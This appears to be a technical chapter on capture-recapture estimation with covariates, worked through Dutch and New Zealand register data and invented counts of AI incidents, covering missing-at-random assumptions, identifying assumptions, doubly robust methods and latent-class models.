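In the Dutch data, every part of the path is weak except the link between marital status and the HKS. The odds of a big-city arrest are about 23 percent lower for unmarried people than for married people, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.58 to 1.02. Removing the link between marital status and big-city arrest raises the deviance by 3.2 on one degree of freedom, less than the usual 5 percent threshold of 3.84.

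These covariates are nearly passive partly because the data are incomplete. If married people were more likely to register with their municipality, marital status would be linked to both registers and would be active, but the model cannot include that link. Gerritse and colleagues imposed it at various strengths, and the missing count ranged from 5,443 to 7,179 for odds ratios between marital status and the GBA of 0.5 to 2. Imposing a link between region and the HKS gave a range of only 6,112 to 6,253. This difference makes sense because marital status is clearly linked to the HKS, while region has almost no link to the GBA.

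### Missing at random

Leaving out those links means making an assumption about the missing values. Statisticians call values missing at random if the chance that a value is missing depends only on the observed variables in the model, so the gaps need not be random in the everyday sense. In the Dutch table, the assumption has two parts. First, among unmarried people in the GBA, those without a police record must be spread over the regions in the same way as those with one, and likewise for married people. Second, among suspects from the same type of region, the share who are unmarried must be the same inside and outside the GBA.

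An analyst cannot refute either part using the counts in the table. The first part is a little strange because the region is where the police arrested someone, and most people in the GBA have never been arrested. In the overview, van der Heijden and colleagues treat the region as an approximation of where a person usually lives, and they admit that the HKS measures this imperfectly. They also warn against filling in covariates that make no sense for people outside the list. For example, a hospital register records each patient's medical problem, but an analyst should not estimate one for everyone in the population register, since many of them have none.

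They also tested the method on simulated data. In one setting, each of two lists held 30 percent of a population of 10,000 and recorded one covariate that the other list did not. The odds ratio was 2 between each list and the other list's covariate, and 5 between the two covariates. Over 25,000 samples, the formula without covariates averaged 9,792, while the EM method averaged 10,007. So even with a strong link between the covariates, ignoring them made the estimate only about 2 percent too low. With a population of 1,000, the EM method was again less biased, but its estimates varied more and its typical error was slightly larger. When the simulated data violated the missing-at-random assumption, the bias could be substantial, especially if the lists covered little of the population.

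The gaps are smaller if only one of several lists lacks the covariate. The overview uses the GBA, an employment register and a register of crime suspects as an example. Analysts could work out from the first two how long people born in Poland had lived in the Netherlands. Length of residence was missing only for the 1,043 people who appeared solely in the suspects register, and the EM algorithm divided them into long and short stays. The problem is different in New Zealand, where the registers all record ethnicity but sometimes give different values for the same person.

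### Empty cells and infinite intervals

Covariates that both registers record can be active without any such guesswork, but each one divides the overlap further. With gender, age and nationality all active, there are 24 strata, and van der Heijden and colleagues' 95 percent interval has no upper limit (section 2).

Only 113 of the 1,085 people in both registers are women. Dividing them by four age groups and three nationalities leaves an average of between nine and ten women per stratum, so some strata must have fewer. If a stratum is expected to have three people in both registers, it will have none in about 5 percent of the simulated data sets used to compute the interval. The estimate is then infinite, as long as the stratum still has someone in each register alone. The upper limit is the value that 2.5 percent of the simulated estimates exceed, so it is infinite once more than 2.5 percent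 of the simulations produce an infinite estimate in any stratum.

Chapman's correction would keep every estimate finite, because it effectively adds one to the overlap in the denominator. But in a stratum with 900 people only in the GBA, two only in the HKS and nobody in both, it would estimate 1,800 missing people, and that number would depend more on the added one than on the data.

Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One keeps all the covariates active but leaves out their joint effects, for example by assuming that gender affects coverage in the same way at every age. That assumption fits these data poorly. With only gender and age in the model, the estimated missing count falls from 5,910 to 5,831, and the deviance rises to 31.2 on six degrees of freedom. A deviance above 12.6 indicates a misfit.

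The other remedy, from section 2, is to make nationality passive. If nationality has no link to the GBA, the three nationalities within each gender and age group can share one estimate of the GBA's coverage. The analyst then divides by eight overlap counts instead of 24. The interval becomes finite because the analyst has assumed that, within these groups, Afghans, Iraqis and Iranians are equally likely to be in the population register. If they are not, the interval may be too high or too low.

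### Seven models for five covariates

The full analysis uses gender, age, nationality, marital status and region. All seven models below link gender and age to both registers, so the table lists only the other covariates.

| Model | Linked to the GBA | Linked to the HKS | Deviance (degrees of freedom) | Population | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | nationality | nationality | 0.0 (0) | 33,098.6 | 32,209 to infinity |
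| N2 | none | nationality | 24.9 (16) | 33,504.1 | 32,480 to 35,468 |
| N3 | nationality | none | 28.8 (16) | 33,504.1 | 32,480 to 35,468 |
| N4 | region | nationality, marital status | 75.7 (72) | 33,504.1 | 32,480 to 35,468 |
| N5 | as N4, with region linked to marital status | as N4 | 75.7 (71) | 33,503.8 | 32,395 to 35,543 |
| N6 | nationality, region | marital status | 523.8 (72) | 33,504.1 | 32,480 to 35,468 |
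| N7 | as N6, with region linked to marital status | as N6 | 289.1 (71) | 33,510.9 | 32,363 to 35,432 |

N2 and N3 both make nationality passive, so they give the same total and the same interval. In N2 the GBA covers all nationalities equally well within each gender and age group, whereas in N3 the HKS does. N2's deviance is just below the usual limit of 26.3 for 16 degrees of freedom, and N3's is just above it.

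N4 adds marital status and region to N2 as passive covariates and fits well. N5 also links marital status to region, which opens a path between the registers, but the deviance stays at 75.7 and the estimated total changes by less than one person. The same link lowered the deviance by 3.2 in a model with no other covariates, so gender, age or nationality probably accounted for the slight sign of a relationship there.

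N6 extends N3 in the same way, but its deviance of 523.8 is surprisingly high, given that N2 and N3 fitted about equally well. The likely cause is that N6 treats nationality and marital status as unrelated within each gender and age group, which has little to do with coverage. N4 puts the two in the same bracket, which allows them to be related. If Afghans, Iraqis and Iranians of the same gender and age differ in how often they are married, N6 will fit badly.

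This would also explain why linking region to marital status lowers the deviance by 235 in N7, when the same link did not improve the fit in N5. Region is unknown for the 26,254 people who are only in the GBA, so the algorithm can assign them regions that connect nationality to marital status indirectly. If so, the lower deviance in N7 is not evidence that marital status varies by region.

### Who is outside the population register

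Van der Heijden and colleagues chose N4 and used it to describe the estimated 6,165 people outside the GBA. Of these, 255 are in the HKS and about 5,910 are in neither register. The last column below shows the share of each group that is in the GBA, calculated from their estimates.

| Group | In the GBA | Outside the GBA | Share of all people outside | GBA coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 15,855 | 3,875 | 63% | 80% |
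| Women | 11,484 | 2,290 | 37% | 83% |
| Aged 15–25 | 7,234 | 1,292 | 21% | 85% |
| Aged 25–35 | 8,361 | 2,167 | 35% | 79% |
| Aged 35–50 | 9,185 | 1,926 | 31% | 83% |
| Aged 50–64 | 2,559 | 780 | 13% | 77% |
| Afghan | 12,819 | 2,951 | 48% | 81% |
| Iraqi | 8,743 | 1,915 | 31% | 82% |
| Iranian | 5,777 | 1,300 | 21% | 82% |

The article lists the nationalities in two different orders, so the Afghan and Iraqi figures may belong the other way round.

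Van der Heijden and colleagues describe the people outside the GBA as more often male, aged between 25 and 50, Afghan and unmarried, and mostly living outside the four largest cities. All of this is also true of the people inside the GBA, of whom 58 percent are men and 64 percent are aged between 25 and 50. Comparing coverage is more informative, and the GBA's coverage is lowest for people aged 50 to 64 and those aged 25 to 35.

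The figures for nationality are much weaker evidence than those for gender and age. N4 assumes that nationality makes no difference to registration once gender and age are known. The estimated mix of nationalities outside the GBA is therefore the same as the mix inside it, apart from a small adjustment for gender and age, and the model was bound to produce coverage of 81 or 82 percent for every nationality. The same applies to marital status, with 54 percent unmarried both inside and outside the GBA. A census office could not use this table to find out which nationality it misses most often.

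Gender and age are active in N4, so the data inform those estimates, but the information about people outside the GBA comes from 255 suspects. Only 21 of them are women, and from these 21 the model estimates 2,290 women. The count could easily have been 16 or 26 by chance, which would change the estimate by more than a fifth. Van der Heijden and colleagues give a confidence interval for the total but not for the groups.

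### How much the overlap can test

N4 also assumes that, within each gender and age group, marital status and region are unrelated except through membership of the registers. Van der Heijden and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that many data sets are too small to test it. Marital status and region are both known only for people in both registers, so the other 26,509 people on record do not contribute directly to the test.

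With 1,085 people in the overlap, a test at the 5 percent level has about a four-in-five chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 between the two covariates. With an overlap of 40, as in the invented AI example in section 1, and the same proportions in each category, the odds ratio would have to be about 8 for the test to have the same chance. Almost any realistic relationship between the sector in one list and the user type in another, for example, would go undetected, and both covariates would look passive. It is more useful than relying on the test to also fit the model with the link, as N5 does, and see how far the total and its interval move.

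## A constructed count of 1,000 AI incidents: unchanged totals that are wrong

This example is invented, including all the capture probabilities, so the true total is known and we can check whether adding a covariate improves the estimate. The Dutch registers don't allow that check because nobody knows how many people are really missing from them. In the example, there were 1,000 AI incidents in one year, 400 in health care and 600 involving consumer products. List A comes from news stories, and list B is a regulator's file of complaints. Linkage is perfect, and every recorded incident has a sector label.

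The tables give expected counts, which are averages over many repetitions. Real counts would vary around them, but leaving out chance makes it easier to see the errors that more data would not fix.

### A news list that covers one sector badly

Suppose list A contains 20 percent of health incidents and 60 percent of consumer incidents, while list B contains half of each. The lists are independent within each sector.

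| | In both | A only | B only | In neither | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 40 | 40 | 160 | 160 | 400 |
| Consumer products | 180 | 180 | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| All incidents | 220 | 220 | 280 | 280 | 1,000 |

The analyst sees only the first three columns of counts. The two-list formula gives 220 × 280 / 220 = 280 missing incidents when applied to the bottom row, for a total of 1,000. It gives 160 and 120 when applied to each sector, which also add up to 280. Both totals are right. Sector is a passive covariate here because only A's coverage depends on it.

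Dividing the total by sector is still worthwhile. Health care accounts for 240 of the 720 incidents on file, or a third, but 160 of the 280 missing ones, or 57 percent. Someone relying on the files would think consumer products cause twice as many incidents as health care, when the true ratio is 1.5 to 1.

An analyst who linked sector to the wrong list would fit [A][BX] instead of [AX][B]. The estimate would still be 280 missing incidents, but the model would put 51 of them in health care and 229 in consumer products, the same ratio as among incidents found only in A (40 to 180). This mistake is easy to detect with 500 complaints, because A holds 20 percent of the health complaints and 60 percent of the consumer complaints, which gives the wrong model a deviance of about 82 on one degree of freedom. With a thirtieth as many incidents, the deviance would be about 2.7, too low to reject the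 model.

### When both lists depend on the sector

Now let B's coverage vary by sector too, while A still catches 20 percent of health incidents and 60 percent of consumer incidents.

| B's coverage of health care and consumer products | In both | A only | B only | In neither | Estimated total, undivided | Estimated total, by sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 220 | 220 | 280 | 280 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
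| 25% and 75% | 290 | 150 | 260 | 300 | 834 | 1,000 |
| 75% and 25% | 150 | 290 | 300 | 260 | 1,320 | 1,000 |

If B includes 25 percent of health incidents and 75 percent of consumer incidents, both lists include a larger share of consumer incidents than of health incidents. They therefore overlap more than independent lists would, and applying the formula to both sectors together gives an estimate of only 834 incidents. Applying it to each sector separately gives 60 × 80 / 20 = 240 missing health incidents and 90 × 180 / 270 = 60 missing consumer incidents, which brings the estimated total back to 1,000. Four fifths of the missing incidents are in health care, compared with less than a quarter of those on file.

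If B's coverage is reversed, the lists complement each other, as in section 1's example, and the undivided estimate rises to 1,320. Das, Kennedy and Jewell give a more extreme example in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, with two equally populous regions. One list holds 90 percent of the people in the first region and 10 percent in the second, and the other list does the reverse. Each list holds half of the population but only 18 percent of the people on the other list, so the undivided formula would give almost 2.8 times the true total.

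Splitting by sector gives the right answer in every row of the table. But a total that stays the same after the split can still be wrong, because the lists can also depend on something that nobody recorded.

### Prominent and obscure incidents

Suppose that half the incidents in each sector are prominent, perhaps because somebody died or the company is famous, and the other half are obscure. Each list catches 80 percent of the prominent incidents and 10 percent of the obscure ones. The lists are independent within each group, but the records don't indicate which group an incident belongs to. Statisticians call this unmeasured heterogeneity, meaning that capture probabilities differ between incidents for reasons that no covariate records.

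| | In both | A only | B only | In neither | Estimated missing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 130 | 50 | 50 | 170 | 19 | 249 |
| Consumer products | 195 | 75 | 75 | 255 | 29 | 374 |
| All incidents | 325 | 125 | 125 | 425 | 48 | 623 |

The estimated total is 623 with or without the split by sector, because neither list's coverage depends on sector. Sector is therefore a passive covariate. The estimate is still 377 below the true count of 1,000.

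The error arises because 400 of the 450 incidents in B are prominent. A holds 325 of B's 450 incidents, or 72 percent. The formula uses that figure as A's coverage of all incidents, but A holds only 45 percent of them.

The usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 604 to 642. It accounts only for chance, so a larger sample would make it narrower relative to the total but no closer to the truth.

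The estimates correctly put 40 percent of the incidents in health care, but only because prominent incidents are equally common in both sectors. If a quarter of health incidents and two thirds of consumer incidents were prominent, the estimated share would fall to 29 percent. Sector would then be an active covariate, but splitting by sector would barely help, raising the estimated total only from 623 to 629. Section 6 discusses whether real incident databases favour prominent cases.

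### The identifying assumption

Suppose a different year had only 623 incidents, each with a 72 percent chance of being in A and an independent 72 percent chance of being in B. On average, 325 would be in both lists, 125 in each list alone and 48 in neither. The counts for listed incidents are the same as those the analyst saw when there were 1,000 incidents. The two years differ only in the number of incidents missing from both lists, so no test of fit can distinguish them.

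*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) therefore divides the analysis into a model of the observed counts, which the data can contradict, and an identifying assumption, the untestable rule that fixes the missing cell. With two lists, the usual assumption is independence, which means that the odds of being in A are the same for incidents inside and outside B. In the example with prominent incidents, those odds are 325 to 125 inside B and 125 to 425 outside it, a ratio of 8.84, whereas the formula assumes a ratio of 1.

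Splitting by sector replaces this assumption with a similar one, that the odds are equal within each sector. If the totals with and without the split differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the two assumptions is false. Both can also be false when the totals agree, as in this example.

Adding a third or fourth list does not remove the problem. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which together named 4,400 people. An earlier study had assumed no four-way interaction among the lists, which gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred to assume that the American Bar Association's list and Human Rights Watch's list were independent. These lists held 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common, so the two-list formula gives 9,691 deaths. Both analyses reproduce the observed counts exactly, so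 the gap of more than 7,000 deaths comes entirely from the identifying assumption.

They made this choice because both organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places and neither had tried to seek out or avoid the other's witnesses. Reasons for or against a four-way interaction, which concerns ratios of odds ratios, are much harder to find. They conclude that an analyst who cannot justify any identifying assumption should not publish an estimate. That standard is demanding for AI incidents, but an analyst should at least be able to explain how incidents get onto each list and why inclusion in one would not affect inclusion in the other.

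### More covariates and doubly robust estimation

An obvious remedy is to measure prominence. If the records showed which incidents were prominent, splitting on that would work:

| | In both | A only | B only | Estimated missing | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 500 |
| Obscure | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 | 500 |

The total would again be 1,000, but 405 of the missing incidents are estimated from an overlap of five. If each list still held 50 obscure incidents but the lists shared seven of them, the estimated number of obscure incidents would be 357 instead of 500. If they shared three, it would be 833. The usual confidence interval for the total runs from about 605 to 1,395, far wider than the interval around the wrong estimate of 623, so an analyst who preferred the more precise estimate would choose the wrong one.

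The measure of prominence also has to be independent of the lists. The number of news stories about an incident would not work, because it is zero for every incident missing from the news list. Company size or severity of harm would be better, though each captures only part of what makes an incident prominent.

Several such covariates would soon produce more strata than the overlap can support. Das and colleagues avoid strata by estimating three probabilities for each incident on file from its covariates:

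- q₁, the chance that a recorded incident of this kind is in A
- q₂, the chance that it is in B
- q₁₂, the chance that it is in both

If the lists are independent given the covariates, the chance that an incident of this kind is on file at all is:

γ = q₁₂ / (q₁ × q₂)

Each recorded incident then stands for 1/γ incidents. For the 230 recorded health incidents in the example with unrecorded prominence, q₁ and q₂ are both 180/230 and q₁₂ is 130/230. This makes γ about 0.92 and the total 249, which is also what the two-list formula gives.

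Machine learning can estimate the three probabilities from many covariates at once, but any errors carry over into the total. Das and colleagues therefore multiply each incident's weight of 1/γ by a correction:

(in A) / q₁ + (in B) / q₂ − (in both) / q₁₂

Each term in parentheses is 1 if true and 0 if false. When the probabilities are right, the correction averages 1 and changes nothing. When they are slightly wrong, it cancels most of the error. The remaining error depends on products of the original errors, so errors of a tenth leave an error on the order of a hundredth. The method is called doubly robust because the result is accurate if the analyst has estimated either q₁ or q₂ well, and either q₁₂ or γ well.

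The name can mislead because the method is robust only to errors in these estimated probabilities. With sector as the only covariate, an analyst who knew q₁, q₂ and q₁₂ exactly would still get 623. Das and colleagues say that their statistical guarantees apply to the quantity the formula defines, whether or not it equals the true capture probability. They designed their simulations so that the lists were independent given the covariate.

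They also applied the method to killings and disappearances in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. They estimated a total of 68,874 victims, with a 95 percent interval of 58,543 to 79,204, from 24,692 recorded victims and covariates such as age, sex and location. The interval does not account for victims who were more likely to come to the attention of several organisations for reasons beyond these covariates.

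*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) relaxes the requirement that every record be complete. It estimates deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza between October 2023 and June 2024. Hospital records, an online survey and social media obituaries together named 29,271 people. The doubly robust estimate was 59,441 deaths, compared with 65,294 without the correction and 64,260 in an earlier study. The correction matters in practice, although the intervals overlap.

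With three lists, the estimate no longer has to assume that the lists are independent. Dulce Rubio and colleagues assume instead that, among people of the same sex, age group and month of death, the odds ratio between any two lists is the same whether or not the third list includes the person. They also assume that missing ages and months are missing at random, given a person's sex and the lists that named them. They find this second assumption plausible because 979 of the 982 incomplete records came from social media alone, and gaps in obituaries probably reflect how people write them. The earlier study had averaged several models with different patterns of dependence between the lists. Dulce Rubio and colleagues object that these models make different identifying assumptions, that at most one of these can be right, and that averaging does not stop the wrong ones from distorting the estimate.

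### Latent classes

If nobody can measure prominence, an analyst might still infer it with a latent-class model. In this model, the incidents fall into a few unobserved groups, each with its own capture probabilities, and the lists are independent within each group. The analyst estimates the groups from the pattern of overlaps. The example with prominent incidents fits this model exactly, with two classes, but two lists do not provide enough information to find them. The analyst has three counts and would have to estimate six quantities, namely the total, the size of one class and four capture probabilities.

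Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues proved that the list counts are sure to determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Two classes therefore need four lists. Their proof includes a recipe for building different populations that produce identical counts, and it gives this pair for three lists:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to find | 500 incidents, 20% chance of being in each list | 750 incidents, 40% chance of being in each list |
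| Easy to find | 500 incidents, 60% chance of being in each list | 125 incidents, 80% chance of being in each list |
| In all three lists | 112 | 112 |
| In two particular lists only | 88 | 88 |
| In one particular list only | 112 | 112 |
| On file | 712 | 712 |
| In no list | 288 | 163 |
| True total | 1,000 | 875 |

Both populations have two classes and independent lists within each class, so even an analyst who knew this could not choose between the totals. In the recipe, every list has the same capture probability within a class. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues leave open whether ruling out such cases would allow more classes.

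Many analysts use more classes than the rule permits. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, by Zens and Sigman, allows up to 100 classes with four lists: media, government, non-governmental, and United Nations or other intergovernmental sources. Its count closely resembles a count of AI incidents, because it covers events, and the worst ones are expected to attract the most reports. The model estimates that an incident with few deaths has a slightly better than 60 percent chance of being recorded, compared with roughly 75 percent for one with many. From 1,562 recorded incidents, it estimates a total of between 2,170 and 2,952.

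The model allows so many classes, but its Bayesian priors, which are probability distributions that the analyst chooses before seeing the data, favour using only a few of them. Zens and Sigman tried 243 alternative sets of priors and got similar totals. The model also uses the number of deaths in each incident, which adds information beyond the list counts, so the limit of one class for every two lists may not apply directly. But stable results under different priors do not show that the lists are independent within classes, and Zens and Sigman acknowledge that the lists may not be. For example, if journalists pick up incidents from the other sources, the model will overestimate how much the lists cover and underestimate the total.

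A model can also combine measured covariates with latent classes. In *Estimating the size of a closed population* (Forcina and Bartolucci, 2021), both the class sizes and the capture probabilities within each class can depend on covariates, and some lists can remain dependent within a class. For AI incidents, this would let prominent cases be more common in one sector than in another. The analyst has to fix the number of classes and restrict how the covariates act to keep the number of unknowns manageable. These restrictions help determine the missing cell, and the assumptions they involve about unreported incidents are difficult to state in plain words.

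### Bounds on the dependence

The remaining option is to report a range instead of a single estimate. Das and colleagues suggest assuming that the lists depart from independence by no more than a stated limit. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) develops intervals that allow for both chance and a stated range of dependence. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) does the same for doubly robust estimates with several lists, by limiting the size of the lists' highest-order interaction.

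With two lists, the analyst multiplies the estimated number of missing incidents under independence by the odds ratio θ, as in section 2. In the example with unrecorded prominence, that number is 48, so a range of 1 to 4 for θ gives totals between 623 and 767. The true total of 1,000 is still outside this range because it corresponds to a θ of 8.84. A range of 1 to 10 for θ would include it, with totals between 623 and 1,056.

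Mixing incidents that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find is enough to produce the odds ratio above 8 here, even if that value may sound extreme. If each list caught 60 percent of prominent incidents and 20 percent of obscure ones, the odds ratio would be 2. Analysts may find it easier to think about such percentages than to choose an odds ratio directly. Even moderate dependence matters in the Kosovo estimates, where raising the odds ratio from 1 to about 1.4 increases the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly based on reported abuses, so its list and the American Bar Association's may overlap more than independent lists would.

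An analyst may be able to defend an assumption about the direction of the dependence with no idea of its size. If being in one list never makes an incident less likely to be in the other, the estimate that assumes independence is a minimum, apart from chance, and "at least 623 incidents" is true. Covariates make such claims safer. When B covered 75 percent of health incidents and 25 percent of consumer incidents, the undivided lists had an odds ratio of 0.45, so "at least 1,320" would have been false. Dividing the lists by sector gave an odds ratio of 1 in each, so the claim would have been "at least 1,000", which is true.

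Bounds are less helpful for the breakdown by sector. If θ can vary independently from 1 to 10 in each sector, between 19 and 192 health incidents and between 29 and 288 consumer incidents are missing. Health care's share of the missing incidents could be anything from 6 to 87 percent. Assuming the same θ in both sectors fixes the share at 40 percent, but the counts provide no way to test that assumption either.

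Assuming the same odds ratio for both contexts can be useful even if it is only approximately true. When a quarter of health incidents and two thirds of consumer incidents are prominent, the true odds ratios are about 9 and 7. A common value of 8 would give 374 health incidents and 630 consumer incidents, reasonably close to the true 400 and 600. To arrive at 8, the analyst would need evidence from outside the two lists, such as a thorough search of a random sample of hospitals that counted the incidents both lists had missed.

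## Māori in four New Zealand registers: a covariate that the lists record differently

An article by van der Heijden and colleagues, first posted in 2020, estimates the number of Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people, from four registers that each record ethnicity separately. A person could therefore have several values for ethnicity, whereas each covariate in the Dutch registers had a single value per person, even if only one register recorded it.

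The registers are the 2013 census, a birth register that starts in 1998, a health register for all ages, and a register of enrolments in tertiary education, which starts in the late 1990s and covers people from about age 13. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, had already linked them. Van der Heijden, Smith and Cruyff (2021), in *Multiple record system estimation with overlapping lists*, give the counts for the 4,401,990 people who are in at least one register:

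| | Census | Births | Health | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 560,427 | 236,673 | 617,205 | 405,063 |
| Not Māori | 3,225,804 | 574,077 | 3,527,874 | 1,763,463 |
| In the register, no ethnicity given | 20,619 | 6,045 | 188,781 | 20,424 |
| Not in the register | 595,140 | 3,585,195 | 68,130 | 2,213,040 |

If Stats NZ could not link a person's record in a register to its central list of residents, the person counts as missing from that register, so failed links look like poor coverage.

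### Records that disagree

Of the 560,427 people recorded as Māori in the census, 108,189 are not recorded as Māori in the health register. Another 31,995 people are recorded as Māori in the health register but not in the census. So for 140,184 people, whether they are counted as Māori depends on which of these two registers is used.

Some of this comes from how the registers collect ethnicity data. Smith, van der Heijden and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating population size of four ethnic groupings in New Zealand* that someone else may assign a person's ethnicity in health data, and that health data record more than one ethnicity for far fewer people than the census does.

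Analysts could handle such conflicts by deleting the conflicting values and treating them as missing. Dulce Rubio and colleagues point out that linked data often contain such gaps, but their assumption that values are missing at random would be hard to defend here. The health register conflicts with the census for at least 19 percent of people recorded as Māori in the census, but for only about 1 percent of everyone else. Deleting the conflicting values and filling them in from people whose records agree would therefore probably produce too few Māori.

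### A separate variable for each record

Van der Heijden and colleagues keep all the records and treat each register's version of ethnicity as a separate variable. For the census and the health register, they use the model [Ac][ac][Ca], where A and C stand for being in the census and in the health register, and a and c stand for the ethnicity that each one records.

The model links being in the census to the health register's record of ethnicity, and being in the health register to the census's record of ethnicity. It has the same structure as the Dutch model with marital status and region, for the reason given in section 3. The term [ac] lets the two records of ethnicity agree often but not always.

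The EM algorithm from section 3 then fills in the ethnicity of people who are in a register but gave none, and the ethnicity that a register would have recorded for people who are not in it.

An invented example with AI incidents shows the steps. Suppose that a news database (A) and a complaints file (C) share 200 incidents, and that each list labels every incident it holds as health care or other. The news database alone holds 160 more, 40 labeled health care and 120 other. The complaints file alone holds 200 more, 70 labeled health care and 130 other. The filled-in table looks like this:

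| Label in A | Label in C | In both | A only | C only | In neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Health care | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 180 |
| Health care | Other | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Other | Health care | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Other | Other | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 440 |
| All incidents | | 200 | 160 | 200 | 160 | 720 |

Of the shared incidents labelled health care in A, 60 have the same label in C and 20 have a different one. The 40 health incidents that appear only in A are therefore split in the same ratio, into 30 and 10. The same method fills the other gaps, and the two-list formula gives the missing cell in each row.

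Of the 720 incidents, 240 are health incidents by A's labels and 220 by C's. The first number is an estimate of how many incidents A would label health care if it held all 720, and the second of how many C would, so neither is an error.

### Why a merged label can change the total

It would be simpler to give each incident one label, using A's label where there is one and C's otherwise. In the example, this leaves 80 shared health incidents, 40 in A only and 70 in C only, so the estimated missing count for health care is 40 × 70 / 80 = 35. For other incidents it is 120 × 130 / 120 = 130. The estimated total rises from 720 to 725.

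The extra five incidents come entirely from merging the labels. A really holds half of the incidents that C labels health care and half of those that C labels other, so its coverage does not depend on C's label. But C is less likely than A to label an incident health care, and the merged label uses C's label only for incidents that A lacks. A therefore appears to hold 53 percent of the health care incidents in C and 48 percent of the others. Since C's coverage does differ by A's label, this false link completes a short path between the lists, and a covariate that should be passive becomes active.

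The effect is small here because the labels mostly agree. It would be larger if the labels disagreed more or if C's coverage differed more between sectors.

### One total and four counts of Māori

Using all four registers, van der Heijden and colleagues estimate a population of 4,422,962, of whom 20,972, about half a percent, are in none of the registers. Even if dependence between the registers meant that the true number missing was twice this estimate, the total would rise by less than half a percent.

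The number of Māori is much less certain, ranging from 645,112 to 775,697 depending on which register's record is used. The gap of 130,585 people is more than six times the estimated number missing from every register, so finding those missing people would still leave the number of Māori uncertain.

For two of the registers, the estimate also relies heavily on filled-in values. The birth register lacks 81 percent of the people on record, because most of them were born before 1998 or abroad. It records 236,673 Māori, just over a third of the lowest of the four estimates, so most of the Māori in the birth register's own estimate are filled in. The model has to assume that the registers' records are related in the same way for adults as for children. This is a strong assumption, because a birth record gives the ethnicity reported for a baby, whereas adults can usually answer the census for themselves.

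### Inferring one status from four records

A government that needs a single number has to choose one register or combine the records. Van der Heijden and colleagues combine them with a latent-class model. Section 4 used latent classes for incidents that are easy or hard to find. Here the classes represent a person's underlying status, which each register records with some error.

As before, the model assumes independence within classes, so the chance of seeing a particular combination of records a, b, c and d is:

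P(a, b, c, d) = sum over classes of P(class) × P(a | class) × P(b | class) × P(c | class) × P(d | class)

With two classes, the model has nine unknowns: the size of one class and, for each class, the chance of a Māori record in each of the four registers. Four yes-or-no records can combine in 16 ways, which gives 15 independent proportions, six more than the number of unknowns, so the fit can be tested. With three registers, there would be seven unknowns and seven proportions, and the fit could not be tested.

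Van der Heijden and colleagues tried two versions of the latent-class analysis. In the first, they estimate the population with the usual log-linear model and then apply the latent-class model to the result. In the second, they fit both models together, so the classes also explain some of the dependence between the variables. Smith and colleagues trust the combined version more because it accounts for the uncertainty in both parts at once. Its estimate is that 16.6 percent of the population belongs to the Māori class, or about 734,000 people if the total is 4,422,962.

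The article by van der Heijden and colleagues also contains a higher latent-class figure of 770,677, or 17.33 percent of a slightly larger total of 4,447,071. This is some 36,000 above the lower figure, so inferring a status narrows the range, but the result still depends on the model.

### How the model resolves a conflict

Smith and colleagues extended the analysis to 2013 to 2020 and to four groups: Māori but not Pacific, Pacific but not Māori, both, and neither. Their model has one class for each group. The table below uses their estimates for 2013. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of the population that each register would record as Māori if it covered everybody.

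| Register | Records a person in the Māori-only class as Māori | Records a person in the "neither" class as Māori | Implied Māori share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 95.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| Births | 95.1% | 0.9% | 16.9% |
| Health | 88.7% | 0.4% | 15.4% |
| Education | 94.0% | 1.1% | 16.9% |

Suppose the census records a person as Māori, the health register records them as non-Māori, and there is no other record. On these estimates, the person has about an 82 percent chance of belonging to one of the two Māori classes. If the two records are reversed, the chance is still about 67 percent. The person is more likely to be Māori in both cases because the registers fail to identify Māori far more often than they record others as Māori by mistake.

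This also explains why the two Māori classes together make up 17.0 percent of the population, slightly more than any single register would record. The latent-class estimate can fall outside the range of the four registers because it is not an average of them.

In the follow-up, Smith and colleagues estimate that there were 822,688 Māori in 2018. This is close to the official estimate of about 816,500, which uses the census and a separate coverage survey. An experimental census built from administrative data has 787,317. The follow-up's estimate of the total population is further off, at 4,817,277, about 83,000 below the official 4,900,600. Nearly all of the difference is in the "neither" group, where the 95 percent interval of 3,660,967 to 3,666,505 excludes the official figure of 3,753,500. The official figures are estimates too, but the narrow interval accounts only for random error.

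### What a latent class stands for

Independence within classes is the assumption most likely to fail. If the same parent fills in a child's birth registration and census form, both may contain the same mistake, and their agreement would count in the model as evidence that they are right. Copying data from one register to another would have the same effect.

The analyst also decides what the classes mean. Van der Heijden and colleagues interpret the class as true Māori status. Smith and colleagues interpret it as a consensus between the registers, and accept that each record may be true under its own register's concept of ethnicity. The second reading seems safer. If four registers of AI incidents all used a narrow definition of "health care incident", a latent-class model would recover that definition, and the analyst could not tell this from the counts.

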